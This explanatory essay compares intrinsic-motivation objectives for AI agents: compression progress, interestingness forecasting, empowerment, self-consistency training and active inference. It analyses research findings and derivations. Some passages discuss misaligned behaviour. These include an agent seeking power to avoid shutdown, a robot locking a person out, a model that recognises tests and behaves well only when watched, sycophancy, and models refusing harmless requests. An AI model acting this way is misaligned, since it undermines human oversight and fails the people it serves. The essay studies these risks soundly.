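Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent with two parts. A compressor looks for shorter descriptions of everything the agent has sensed and done, and a controller chooses the actions. The controller's reward is the number of bits that the compressor has just saved:

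$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1) = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is the agent's whole history up to step $t+1$, and $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ are the compressor before and after its latest improvement. $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs to reproduce history $h$, including the bits that describe the model.

Both terms use the same history because the agent would otherwise lose reward whenever it sensed something new. For example, a record of coin tosses grows by one bit with every toss, so today's description could be longer than yesterday's even if the compressor had improved.

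The bits that describe the model have to count because otherwise an agent could earn a reward by memorising noise. A table of 1,000 coin tosses predicts every toss, but it takes 1,000 bits to store, so the agent saves no bits.

For example, an agent might have three screens to watch, each showing 1,000 readings of 0 or 1. The first always shows 0. The second shows coin tosses. The third repeats one irregular block of ten zeros and ten ones. The agent already knows about constant screens and can describe the first in, say, 10 bits, but it has not yet noticed the repetition on the third. Once it does, it can describe that screen using 20 bits for the block and perhaps 30 for the instruction to repeat it.

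| Screen | Different blocks of 20 readings | Wrong guesses per 1,000, before and after learning | Description, before and after learning | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0, then 0 | 10 bits, then 10 | 0 bits |
| Coin tosses | 50 | about 500, then about 500 | 1,000 bits, then 1,000 | 0 bits |
| Repeated block | 1 | about 500, then 0 | 1,000 bits, then 50 | 950 bits |

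A reward for novelty depends on how often the agent has seen something before. If the agent counts blocks of 20 readings, the coin tosses score highest because nearly every block is new, and the repeated block scores no better than the constant screen. With a reward for prediction error, which depends on how badly the agent guesses, the coin tosses also score highest in the long run, but the repeated block scores as high as noise until the agent understands it and as low as the constant screen afterwards. With a reward for compression progress, the repeated block scores highest, but only while the agent is still learning it.

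Schmidhuber's 1990 version rewarded prediction error. He later described this as optimistic because it assumed that a predictor will improve wherever it makes mistakes. In 1991 he began to reward the predictor's improvements instead.

He calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while the description is still getting shorter. A favourite song can therefore remain beautiful after it has become boring. He uses the same idea to explain the appeal of science, art and jokes, mostly with anecdotes and informal examples. He suggests testing it by asking people to learn patterns and report whether their enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest.

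### Predicting future progress

An agent has to choose what to work on before it can know how many bits the work will save. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) therefore treat interestingness as a forecast in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. The slides for their position paper, *Position*, define it as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement".

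An agent could try to learn such forecasts from experience, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber give three reasons why this is hard: the correct forecast changes as the agent learns, each example may require a round of training, and it is difficult to tell which data caused an improvement. They ask whether past progress on an object is enough to predict further progress.

In the mathematical version, the string $x$ is the agent's compressed experience followed by the new object. An object can then be interesting because it contains a pattern or because it helps to compress what the agent already knew. $K^r(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ within $r$ steps. As $r$ increases, this length stays the same until a slower but shorter program can finish in time, and then it drops. Each drop is a breakthrough, and the forecast is about whether there will be another.

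The argument relies on counting strings. If a string's shortest description has $k$ bits, and $m$ of them describe its structure, the other $k - m$ bits describe accidental detail, so about $2^{k-m}$ strings have the same pattern of breakthroughs.

Suppose the best description of an object so far is 240 bits long. The last breakthrough came from a 100-bit model, and the agent has not found another among models of up to 150 bits. If there is nothing more to find, the object is one of about $2^{140}$ strings. If there is another breakthrough, its model needs at least 150 bits, which leaves at most about 90 bits of detail, so the object is one of only about $2^{90}$ strings. If all strings of the same length are equally likely, the chance of another breakthrough is about $2^{-50}$.

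The general result is

$$P(\text{another breakthrough}) = 2^{-(t-\hat{m}) + O(\log \hat{n})}$$

where $\hat{m}$ is the size of the model behind the last breakthrough, $t$ is the size that the search has reached, and $\hat{n}$ is the length of the object. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call $t - \hat{m}$ the stagnation length. Every additional bit of it halves the chance. The term $O(\log \hat{n})$ can multiply the result by some power of the object's length, so the formula describes a trend and does not give a usable probability.

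The forecast also depends on what kind of world the agent lives in. The count above assumes that someone types strings at random. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also consider a world where someone types programs at random and the agent sees their output, which makes regular strings more common. In the example, this makes another breakthrough about 89 times more likely and raises its average saving from 2 bits to about 45, so the expected progress is about 2,000 times higher. Under a third assumption, which makes strings that take long to compute less likely, the chance of another breakthrough is practically zero.

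They conclude that, all else being equal, an agent should turn to the object on which it made progress most recently. In their theory, the size of the last improvement hardly matters, although existing methods often rely on it. They expect this to be different in some parts of nature, such as weather or biology, where a long record of discoveries may better predict further ones.

No real machine could follow the theory exactly, because the time that corresponds to each additional bit of model grows faster than any computable function. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the trend in three simple computing systems:

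- 2-Tag systems, which repeatedly rewrite a string of symbols (about 120 million programs)
- Rule 110, a row of cells that change according to their neighbours (about 34 million starting patterns)
- Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven (about 2.3 billion programs)

Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps. Among programs with the same output, they counted a breakthrough each time a slower program was shorter than all the faster ones. In all three systems, recent progress predicted further progress, and expected progress shrank the longer stagnation lasted. In an earlier version of the paper, they state that they left out 2-Tag outputs with no breakthroughs, which raises the averages but probably doesn't create the trend.

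These experiments support the forecast for very short programs. No agent in them chose what to study, so they don't show how an agent rewarded for interestingness would behave.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also don't argue against empowerment. They compare criteria such as novelty, prediction error, information gain and learning progress, but don't include empowerment. They chose to analyze compression progress because it allowed them to use algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest programs. They expect their results to largely carry over to other notions of interestingness. They ask what an agent should study and don't discuss how much control it should have while it does so.

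### What a language model judges to be interesting

In 2023, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues used the word differently in *OMNI*. They argued that an agent looking for learnable tasks will find countless trivial ones, such as small variations on tasks it has already mastered. They therefore used a language model to identify tasks that people would consider new and worthwhile. Because the model was trained on a great deal of human writing, they expected it to have learned what people think matters.

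Faldor and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 with OMNI-EPIC, which also generates code for the environments of new tasks. MAGELLAN (Gaven and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what Schmidhuber meant by interestingness, because it guides a language model agent by predicting the agent's learning progress on possible goals.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI's approach works in practice, but they doubt that it always will. A machine may learn nothing from something that would teach a person, because the two learn differently and have different knowledge. A language model also has no special access to what it could still learn. And its judgement may be poor in fields that people have not yet explored, where an open-ended learner would most need guidance.

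These are good reasons not to treat human judgement as a measure of a machine's learning progress. But the two meanings of interestingness serve different purposes. Compression progress measures what a particular learner gains, and a language model can help exclude learnable things that nobody cares about.

### Thirty hours without a task

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, October 2026) reports what thirteen language model agents did when each spent thirty hours alone on a simulated island without being given a task. Each agent was a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7. It received text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the system reset the island and started a new session with the agent, which kept only the files it had written.

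The first message of each session was "Begin", and a program prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. But a file in the agent's workspace described it as curious, easily bored, and interested in exploring and learning. The researchers did not calculate compression progress or any other measure of interestingness, and the agents received no reward, so the experiment doesn't test Schmidhuber's objective.

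The agents climbed hills, built towers, spelled out words with cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Some ran experiments. One noticed that a block it threw during a jump flew unusually far, guessed that the block picked up the jump's speed, and confirmed this by throwing another on the way down. Six agents discovered this technique, which the island's designers had not known about.

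The researchers then gave each agent an hour for each of four tasks and compared it with fresh copies that had never been on the island:

| Task | After thirty hours | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the highest peak | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
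| Throw a block onto the peak without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The language model had not changed, so the agents could carry over only what they had written down. To confirm this, the researchers deleted particular entries. The island starts with enough cubes for two towers of five, and throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers removed every mention of creating cubes from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same.

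Notes could also do harm. One agent had wrongly written that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the claim. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never reached one. It spent 25 sessions in a row laying out figures on the ground, such as an anchor and a butterfly. Describing the agent as easily bored did not prevent this narrow routine, although the figures varied.

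The comparison is good evidence that activity without a task can leave an agent with useful knowledge. It does not show that curiosity was the cause, because the fresh copies had the same description and differed only in experience. The researchers also ran five agents without the description, but did not include them in the comparison with fresh copies. No group spent the thirty hours seeking control or practising assigned tasks. The most useful discoveries, such as how to make more cubes, were new ways to affect the island, so an agent that sought empowerment would also have had a reason to use them.

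According to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but said the paper does not establish whether the models are really playing. Her doubt is about what happens inside the agents and does not affect the scores.

### Patterns that are not worth finding

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), Moshe Looks objected that some things are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition but not to people, a point he credited to Steve Rayhawk. One example is pseudorandom numbers. A short program generates them from a starting value, or key, and they look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the key.

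Suppose a machine generates 1,000 zeros and ones from a 20-bit key, and the agent knows the program but not the key. It can try the roughly one million possible keys until one fits. Its description of the output then shrinks from 1,000 bits to 20, and it earns 980 bits, more than it got from the repeated block. If the machine uses a new key for every 1,000 readings, the agent can keep earning 980 bits each time indefinitely, while learning nothing about the rest of the world from the keys. Belikov is therefore right that fixation is not limited to empowerment, even though his switch would not cause it here.

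Schmidhuber's theory partly answers this. He expects an agent to get bored with data when compressing it takes more effort than compressing something else. This protects the agent from long keys, since each additional bit doubles the search, but it would still be drawn to short ones. He also suggests adding the logarithm of the compressor's running time to $C$. This doesn't solve the problem, because it counts the time the finished program needs to reproduce the history, not the time the agent spent finding that program. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's rule could even make the problem worse, because an agent that treats the machine as one object will nearly always have made its most recent progress on the machine.

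Looks's second objection is that people give too much weight to immediate rewards, so they often prefer rewards that are structured to stop them from being satisfied too soon. A television series that ends every episode on a cliffhanger may therefore hold their attention better than one that teaches them more. This is a problem for compression progress as a theory of human taste, but an artificial agent need not share this weakness.

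What an agent finds interesting also depends on how it learns. In Schmidhuber's example, a simple statistical learner that tries to predict each digit of π from the last few does no better than guessing, so it finds π as boring as noise. A learner that searches for programs could find the short one that computes all the digits. Schmidhuber treats this dependence as part of the theory and uses it to explain why people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than people who have not. A designer's choice of learning algorithm can therefore change an agent's preferences, just as the choice of sensor and horizon can change what an empowerment agent prefers.

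The reward counts savings over the whole history, so it also depends on when the agent learns something. An agent that works out the 16-setting switch after 100 turns receives 356 bits, while one that takes 1,000 turns receives 3,956. A controller that plans ahead could therefore increase its reward by collecting many similar readings before the compressor finds the pattern. Discounting later rewards would reduce this incentive.

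### Things an agent can learn about but not influence

Compression progress does not distinguish between things an agent can influence and things it can only watch. Suppose an agent pulls the workshop's levers 20 times before it works out which lamp each one lights. Recording the results took 40 bits, and writing down the wiring takes about 5, so the agent saves about 35. Compressing the repeated block on the screen saves 950 bits. An agent that seeks compression progress would therefore watch the screen first, although it cannot change anything there.

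An agent can benefit from learning about things it cannot control. A sailor, for example, cannot move the tide but still needs to predict it. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve later tasks. This is plausible if learning takes no time, but an agent with limited time may spend it all on the screen and never learn about the levers.

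Compression progress can also lead an agent to acquire control, because acting skilfully produces new patterns to learn. Schmidhuber describes learning to juggle three balls as an adult. At first he could keep them up for one second, then two, then four, and he noticed himself grinning in the mirror whenever he improved. An agent driven by compression progress would practise a skill while it was still improving and then lose interest, whereas an empowerment agent would value the skill for as long as it increased what the agent could do.

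The two objectives differ in a similar way over survival. A curious agent maximises the total reward it expects over the rest of its life:

$$u(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T} r_{\text{int}}(\tau)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the time of the agent's death. Interestingness gives an agent a reason to stay alive as long as it still expects to learn a lot. But an agent that has learned everything within reach expects no more reward, so it no longer has that reason to avoid death.

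Suppose such an agent stands at a gap with the repeated-block screen on the other side. If a jump has a 99% chance of killing it, the expected gain is 0.01 × 950 = 9.5 bits, compared with zero for staying, so it jumps. An agent that follows the greedy empowerment rule and has 4 bits of empowerment at its switch would take the same risk only if it expected more than 400 bits on the other side. Schmidhuber acknowledges that curiosity can be harmful but sets the possibility aside.

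The same lack of interest in control removes one reason for an agent to seek power over people. Once the robot that shares a room with a person understands the lamps, it gains nothing directly by locking the door. It may still want power as a means, for example to keep people from taking away its data or switching it off. It could also have a reason to experiment on people, since human behaviour contains many patterns it has yet to learn. A designer would still need to restrict what it may do to people.

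### Interestingness together with empowerment

Interestingness gives an agent a reason to study the switch and then leave it, which empowerment alone does not. But it gives the agent little reason to keep abilities it already understands. Interestingness is therefore a better objective than empowerment for learning, but a poor replacement for it in an agent that must also stay able to act.

A designer who wants both empowerment and interestingness could add the two rewards together. Suppose the agent receives 4 bits of empowerment reward for every step at the switch, and none on the way to the repeated block or in front of it. The block is worth 950 bits, so the trip increases the total reward if it takes fewer than about 237 steps. A pattern worth 100 bits would justify a trip of fewer than 25 steps. Although both rewards are measured in bits, empowerment describes what the agent could do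 at each step, while the interestingness reward is given once for a discovery. The designer would again have to choose a weight.

"All else being equal" suggests that the agent could instead go wherever it expects the most compression progress, and use empowerment only to choose between places where it expects equally little. It would learn how the switch is wired, go to the screen, and return to the switch only when there was nothing else to learn.

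This agent would still jump across the gap, because it would rank even a small expected discovery above all its control. Setting a minimum for expected empowerment would prevent that, much as Catenacci Volpi and Polani set a minimum for reward. But if the minimum were too high, the agent would stay out of narrow tunnels, including those that lead to something worth learning.

Neither the island experiment nor Herrmann and Schmidhuber's programs tested such a combination. The closest evidence is still from Mantiuk and colleagues, who tested empowerment combined with information gain.

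## Would self-consistency be a better objective?

Self-consistency is agreement between what an agent predicts or says about itself and what it does. A designer might reward this agreement instead of control or discovery, because people could then anticipate the agent more easily. The word has three meanings that matter here, and the switch with 16 settings and 16 lamps illustrates them:

| What has to agree | Example |
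|---|---|
| The agent's prediction of its own actions, and its actions | It predicts that it will choose setting 7, and it does. |
| The agent's model of the world, and what it brings about | It expects to see lamp 7, and turns it on. |
| The agent's account of its behaviour, and its behaviour | It reports that it only ever uses setting 7, and this is true. |

Self-consistency is also the name of an older technique for language models that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. The model answers the same question several times, and a program takes the most common answer. This technique doesn't change the model or compare the model's behaviour with any prediction or account of it.

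The researchers who developed the three ideas had other purposes than replacing empowerment, so the comparison made here rests on the definitions and is not theirs. For accurate self-prediction, the definitions conflict in one respect. The effective empowerment of a single action cannot exceed the uncertainty about that action:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) \leq H(A \mid s)$$

If an agent in state $s$ can predict its next action with certainty, the right-hand side is zero, so its effective empowerment is zero. An agent that always chooses setting 7 still has a channel capacity of 4 bits, but a reward for self-prediction gives it no reason to prefer this switch to one with a single setting.

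### Scoring answers together

The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a general case for training language models this way. Ordinary training scores a model's answers one at a time, but some faults show up only when somebody compares answers. A sycophantic model, for example, changes its answer to suit the user's opinion, and each answer may look reasonable by itself.

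They therefore propose a function $\phi$ that scores a whole set of inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ together with the model's outputs $y_1, \ldots, y_n$. Training should raise its average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, \ldots, x_n, y_1, \ldots, y_n)\right]$$

For sycophancy, $\phi$ compares the answers to two versions of a question that differ only in the user's opinion. It is 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they don't. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time to users who hope for a yes, and 30% of the time to users who hope for a no. Its answers agree with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, so its average score is −0.66. A model that always answers "yes", or always answers "no", scores 0, the maximum, even when that answer is wrong. A model that ignores the user's opinion but answers "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability scores −0.5 on average, so this $\phi$ penalises randomness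 as well as sycophancy.

Because agreement doesn't guarantee truth, the position paper combines $\phi$ with an ordinary training objective. In the simplest version, the model maximises the ordinary objective plus $\lambda$ times the average of $\phi$, where the designer chooses the weight $\lambda$.

The framework also covers a model's statements about its own behaviour. Training can change either the statement or the behaviour to make them match. For example, a model that predicts it will get 70% of its maths answers right should get about 70% right. Checking this requires someone to mark the answers, so it needs information from outside the model. This kind of consistency also doesn't require competence, since a model that predicts 0% and gets everything wrong is perfectly consistent.

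Pres, Li and colleagues argue that these faults persist in the largest models even though developers have nearly used up the text available for training. They also argue that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a good answer, so a language model can do much of the judging. One objection is that their approach only moves the difficulty into the choice of $\phi$. They reply that a relation between answers is often easier to specify than the right behaviour in every case. They don't want perfectly consistent models, and they accept that consistency may make a model worse at tasks where it should adapt to the context.

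Self-consistency objectives also raise safety concerns. People who judge explanations may reward those that merely sound plausible. Strong pressure to be consistent might also lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when somebody is testing it. A model with harmful aims could then behave well during tests. The position paper argues that deception becomes harder to keep up as the number of comparisons grows, and that a model trained to describe itself accurately might simply report its intentions. These answers are largely speculative, and the paper still recommends separate tests for deception.

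### Training a model to match its own account

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, put the idea into practice in June 2026. They gave a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two kinds of prompt. One, $x_{\text{meta}}$, asks how the model behaves in a certain kind of case, and the other, $x$, is a case of that kind. The model writes its explanation $y_{\text{meta}}$ and its response $y$ separately, without seeing one while it writes the other. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

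$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(y_{\text{meta}}, y;\, x_{\text{meta}}, x)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is high when the explanation predicts the response. Because either side can change, they split the loss in two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ training changes only the responses, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the explanations. The method is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt:

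1. The model writes eight or ten candidate answers for each side it is training.
2. It also produces a reference explanation and a reference response, the ones it considers most likely.
3. $\phi$ scores each candidate explanation against the reference response, and each candidate response against the reference explanation.
4. The update makes candidates with above-average scores more likely.

The first task used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and its own probability of heads. The model learned to produce realistic flips for all of them, but it learned to state the probability for only 50. Of the other 50, the researchers used 40 for consistency training and kept 10 for testing. They changed only the explanations, and scored a stated probability $p$ by how well it predicted the model's own flips:

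$$\phi = \frac{h \log_2 p + t \log_2 (1-p)}{h + t}$$

Here $h$ and $t$ are the numbers of heads and tails. For 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated probability of heads of 0.7 scores −0.88, while 0.5 scores −1 and 0.9 scores −1.10. The most accurate report gets the highest score, and nobody has to tell the model the true probability.

The researchers measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect reports, 0 for reports no better than always stating the average, and negative for worse ones. On the 40 training coins, $R^2$ against the model's own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the 10 test coins it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about the same as the 0.62 for a model that had been given the true probabilities of the 40 coins. This is good evidence that a model can learn to report a regularity in its own behaviour, although the exact figures are uncertain because the test used only ten coins and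 one random seed.

The second task used requests that test a model's safety rules. The model had to write a rule of two or three sentences stating what it would and wouldn't write for a given kind of request. Eight copies of the language model then acted as a jury and judged whether its response followed the rule. The researchers told four of them to favour a particular ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and four to reject one. They expected a vague rule to divide such a jury.

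They then tested the explanations using a different language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an auditor. In one test, the auditor predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the model's explanation. In another, the auditor read the model's rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse under that rule.

| What training changed | Auditor's errors when it saw the explanation | Requests refused as the rule required | Successful harmful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
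|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% more | 36% | 15% | 1% or 3% |
| Explanations | 81% fewer | 92% | below 15% | 3% |
| Both | 66% fewer | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Responses | 29% more | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

Explanation training made the model much easier to predict, while behaviour training made it safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The paper implies two different starting values for these requests. The rise from 36% to 92% may overstate the improvement in accuracy, because the auditor wrote the requests from the rule. After training, the rules involved more extreme harms, which the model was more likely to refuse anyway. The 400 borderline requests are the fairer test because they did not depend on the rules.

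It is also unclear how much of the change in responses came from consistency. The researchers trained another model to give responses it would endorse, without showing the judge any stated rule. That model did slightly better than the one given behaviour training when the auditor wrote requests from its rules.

### When a rule and a response conflict

One of Pres and colleagues' examples shows what consistency leaves open. A user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements for signs of "cultural fit" with a university, and to flag minority candidates who might struggle with its traditional values. The original model has a rule against promoting discrimination but offers to help. Training can remove the conflict from either side:

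| Version | Stated rule | Response | Jurors who found them consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing that promotes violence, harassment or discrimination | Offers to look for signs of a match or mismatch | 0 of 8 |
| Explanation training | No suicide instructions, recipes for explosives or home addresses of public figures | Asks for the statements, with a warning that fit is hard to judge | 8 of 8 |
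| Behaviour training | No hate speech, personal attacks or help with discrimination | Refuses, and offers advice on assessing candidates fairly | 8 of 8 |

Both changes earn the full score, but they have opposite effects on the applicants. In the second row, the model still helps to single them out, and only its stated rule has changed. That is more honest than before, and readers of the new rule can see that it no longer forbids discrimination. But $\phi$ does not favor the refusal. The designer chooses between the two changes by setting $\lambda$, which requires a view about whether the rule or the response was right.

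A second example is a request for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to pursue. The original model wrote the policy. After explanation training, it still wrote the policy, under a rule that now covered only hacking, suicide and physical harm. After behaviour training, it refused, although its stated rule covered only claims to be conscious or to have emotions, and the policy didn't need to include any such claims. The jury unanimously passed both trained versions.

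The second verdict was possible because the jurors judged whether a response followed a rule, not whether the rule predicted the response. A refusal rarely breaks a rule about what not to write. Pres and colleagues switched from asking for predictions to judging compliance because the jurors' probabilities varied too little to train on, and they call this switch their biggest limitation.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

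Self-AIXI is an idealised agent based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, weighs each by how well it fits the agent's experience, and searches all possible future actions for the plan with the most expected reward. No real computer could do this. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues replaced the search with learning. Self-AIXI predicts what it will do later and uses that prediction to estimate the value of each action it could take now.

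The prediction is a weighted average over candidate policies $\pi$:

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the agent's history and $\omega$ is the weight of each policy, which rises when the policy predicts the agent's actions well. Suppose two policies have equal weight, and one goes left 90% of the time and the other 30%. The agent first predicts a 60% chance of going left. If it goes left, the weights become 75% and 25%, and its next prediction is 75%.

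At each step, Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, then updates its predictions of its own behavior based on what it did. It receives no reward for predicting itself. Catt and colleagues prove that it converges to AIXI. Their result supports self-prediction as a way to plan, but not as an objective.

### Does self-prediction amount to empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that one term in Self-AIXI amounts to variational empowerment, the estimate that an agent gets by replacing an exact calculation with a decoder. If they were right, an agent that learned to predict itself would also be learning to seek control. They start from this rule for choosing an action:

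$$\arg\max_a \left\{ Q(h,a) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)} \right\}$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\lambda$ is a weight. They intend the second term to move the agent's predicted behaviour towards optimal behaviour.

Next, they write $z$ for a sequence of actions, $h$ for the history before it and $h'$ for the history after it. With a decoder $q(z \mid h')$, variational empowerment splits into two parts:

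$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{q(z \mid h')}{p(z \mid h)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(z \mid h')}{p(z \mid h)}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z \mid h') \,\|\, q(z \mid h')\big)$$

The first part is the mutual information, whose maximum is empowerment, and the second is the gap between the mutual information and the decoder's estimate of it. They identify $p(z \mid h')$ with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and $q(z \mid h')$ with the agent's self-prediction $\zeta$. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the gap shrinks to zero. They conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum and that AIXI itself maximises empowerment.

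The split is correct, but it doesn't show that self-consistency is a better objective. Closing the gap makes the estimate accurate without giving the agent any more control. An agent whose button does nothing can have a perfect decoder and correctly estimate its empowerment at zero bits. An agent rewarded only for sitting in a closet will learn to predict itself perfectly and stay there.

The step that introduces the two policies is a more serious problem. A decoder infers the agent's action from its result, whereas a policy gives the probability of each action before the result is known. Suppose an agent sets a working light switch to up or down with equal probability. Anyone who sees the lamp can tell which it chose, so $p(z \mid h') = 1$. The policy gave that choice a probability of ½, so the empowerment is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. If $p(z \mid h')$ were the policy, it would also be ½, and the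 result would be log₂(½/½) = 0 bits. The substitution removes the empowerment that the formula was supposed to measure. Over several steps, only the influence of observations on later actions remains, which is plasticity.

The action rule has problems too. The abstract calls the term an established part of Self-AIXI, but Hayashi and Takahashi state that the original agent corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, where the term disappears. With $\lambda$ above zero, the term has the opposite of its intended effect. If the optimal policy takes one of two actions 90% of the time and the agent predicts 50% for each, the action the optimal policy favors loses about 0.59 points and the other gains about 1.61. An appendix gives $\lambda$ as positive in one place and negative in another.

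The derivation therefore doesn't show that self-prediction and empowerment coincide. It also doesn't establish the paper's claim that universal agents seek power for its own sake, although an agent with an empowerment term would.

### Making the world fit the model

Active inference comes from neuroscience. An agent has a model that includes the observations it expects to make, and it acts to make its actual observations match them. For example, an animal's model might give a high probability to a body temperature of 37 °C. A cold animal could remove the mismatch by changing that expectation or by finding somewhere warm. In the usual version, the expectations that act as preferences stay fixed while the agent plans, so the animal finds somewhere warm.

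Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, compares this theory with empowerment by treating both as ways to seek variety within limits. An empowerment agent seeks a variety of observations that its actions can control. An active inference agent also keeps its options varied, but its observations have to fit its model. It prefers plans $\pi$ with a low expected free energy:

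$$G_\pi = D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, P(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}\left[H(P(o \mid s))\right]$$

The first term, risk, is the difference between the observations $o$ the plan would lead to and those preferred under the model, $P(o)$. The second, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about what the agent will observe given the state of the world $s$.

Suppose an agent's model encodes a preference for a lamp to be on 90% of the time. In one room, the lamp is randomly on 90% of the time, and the agent cannot affect it. In another, the agent has a reliable switch and leaves the lamp on. The agent sees the lamp clearly in both rooms, so there is no ambiguity.

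| Room | Risk | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Random lamp, on 90% of the time | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Reliable switch, left on | 0.15 bits | 1 bit |

The first room scores slightly better on expected free energy because the lamp's behavior exactly matches the preferences in the model. An empowerment agent would choose the second room, so the two objectives can lead to different choices even in a very simple world.

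Kiefer quotes a claim by Friston and colleagues that "empowerment is a special case of active inference, when we can ignore risk". If every plan is equally risky, the agent prefers predictable observations and, in a fuller version of the theory, a variety of plans. Kiefer's derivation writes the mutual information between plans and observations as $H(\pi) - H(o \mid \pi)$. This mixes the two correct forms, $H(o) - H(o \mid \pi)$ and $H(\pi) - H(\pi \mid o)$, and can give a different answer. For a hundred actions that all have the same result, Kiefer's expression can reach log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, while empowerment is zero. The expression equals the mutual information when each plan has one certain result that no other plan shares, so the special case is narrower than the quotation suggests.

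Kiefer stresses that active inference is distinctive in requiring the agent to fit its model. This requirement gives the agent a reason to survive, because death would take its observations far from those it prefers. But how good that reason is depends on the preferences. An agent that prefers darkness and silence could meet the requirement by staying in an empty cellar, while an empowerment agent would try to leave.

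### Doing nothing, or doing harm, consistently

An agent that always leaves its switch at setting 1 can predict its choice, expect lamp 1 to light, and report its habit truthfully. It is self-consistent in all three senses but achieves nothing. A language model can do the same by saying that it refuses every request and then refusing them all.

Pres, Li and colleagues reply that nobody should train for consistency alone. In *Self-CTRL*, they added a reward for engaging with a request unless the stated rule called for refusal, and they mixed in ordinary examples of following instructions. This kept the model from refusing everything, though it still refused more harmless requests. The reply is a sensible answer to the practical problem, but it concedes the objection, because the incentive to be useful comes from the added rewards.

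Vague rules are harder to exclude. Pres and colleagues found that models often ended up reporting "be safe" in every situation, a principle compatible with almost any response. Asking for specific criteria and using a divided jury helped with Llama, but not much with Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly every request. The jurors agreed from the start, and a vague rule scored as well as a precise one because the model refused too rarely to test either. Consistency training therefore needs someone to supply cases on both sides of a rule.

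A self-consistent agent can still do harm. The robot that locks a person out of the room with the lamps could predict that it will lock the door, expect to find it locked, and tell the person in advance, and it would get a perfect score on every measure. The best reply is that the warning is useful in itself. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but an accurate description of it lets people see where the model will fail. Likewise, a person who knows about the robot's plan can stay in the room or take the key.

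That reply works only if the person can act on the warning and the account covers the cases that matter. *Self-CTRL* trains explanations on the behaviour that appears during training, so the explanations can miss rare behaviour, and the researchers didn't test the method on requests designed to expose such gaps. Consistency training can also strengthen an existing fault. The position paper cites experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built to study such problems.

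Self-consistency is a weaker objective than empowerment for choosing actions, because it gives an agent no reason to gain abilities or keep the ones it has. It is more useful for training an agent's reports about itself. A designer could use empowerment or a task to train the actions and use self-consistency to train only the reports, as *Self-CTRL* does at $\lambda = 0$. The robot would then warn accurately about the door, but a reason to leave the door unlocked would have to come from another part of its objective.
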